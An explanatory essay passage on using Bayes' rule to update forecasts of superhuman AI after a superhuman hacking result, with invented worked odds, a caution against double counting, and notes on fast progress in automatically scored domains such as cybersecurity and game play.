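How much a superhuman result should change a forecast depends on how likely it was anyway. In Bayes' rule,

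new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the hypothesis is true)/(chance of the result if it is false)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance, or odds of 0.25, that AI will be superhuman in most fields within three years. A superhuman hacking result seems 90% likely if AI will reach that level, and 60% likely even if it won't, because hacking suits AI so well. Seeing the result raises the odds to 0.25 × 0.9/0.6 = 0.375, a probability of about 27%.

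Now suppose the superhuman result is in running hospitals, and that this result has a 30% chance of occurring if the hypothesis is true but only a 3% chance if it is false. The odds that the hypothesis is true rise to 2.5 to 1, a probability of about 71%. These inputs are invented, but they show why success in a field that suits AI badly should change a forecast much more than success in a field that suits it well.

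A forecaster also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If general improvements produced the hacking skill, a forecaster who already knew the model's coding and reasoning scores should have expected much of it. They should then revise their forecast less after seeing the hacking result than someone who hadn't followed AI.

A model that is superhuman at hacking is probably also very good at related work, such as debugging, and other leading companies will probably have similar models within months. Rapid progress is also likely in other fields where attempts can be scored automatically and failures do little harm. For example, Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of games at its basic difficulty.

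AI's skill at cybersecurity isn't a reasonable basis for predicting when it will be superhuman at law or management, or for assuming that a model that can take over a hardened network can run the company that owns it. Today's failures at open-ended work also don't show that AI will keep failing at it. Opus 4.6 almost never succeeded at writing exploits by itself, but its successor did so routinely about two months later.

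Epoch AI plans to expand and repeat its test of whether a model can invent a training method. The early-sign position would become much more plausible if a new model matched a human invention it had never seen and reported its results honestly. If models kept setting records in hacking for another year or two and still failed that test, the local-peak position would become much more plausible instead.
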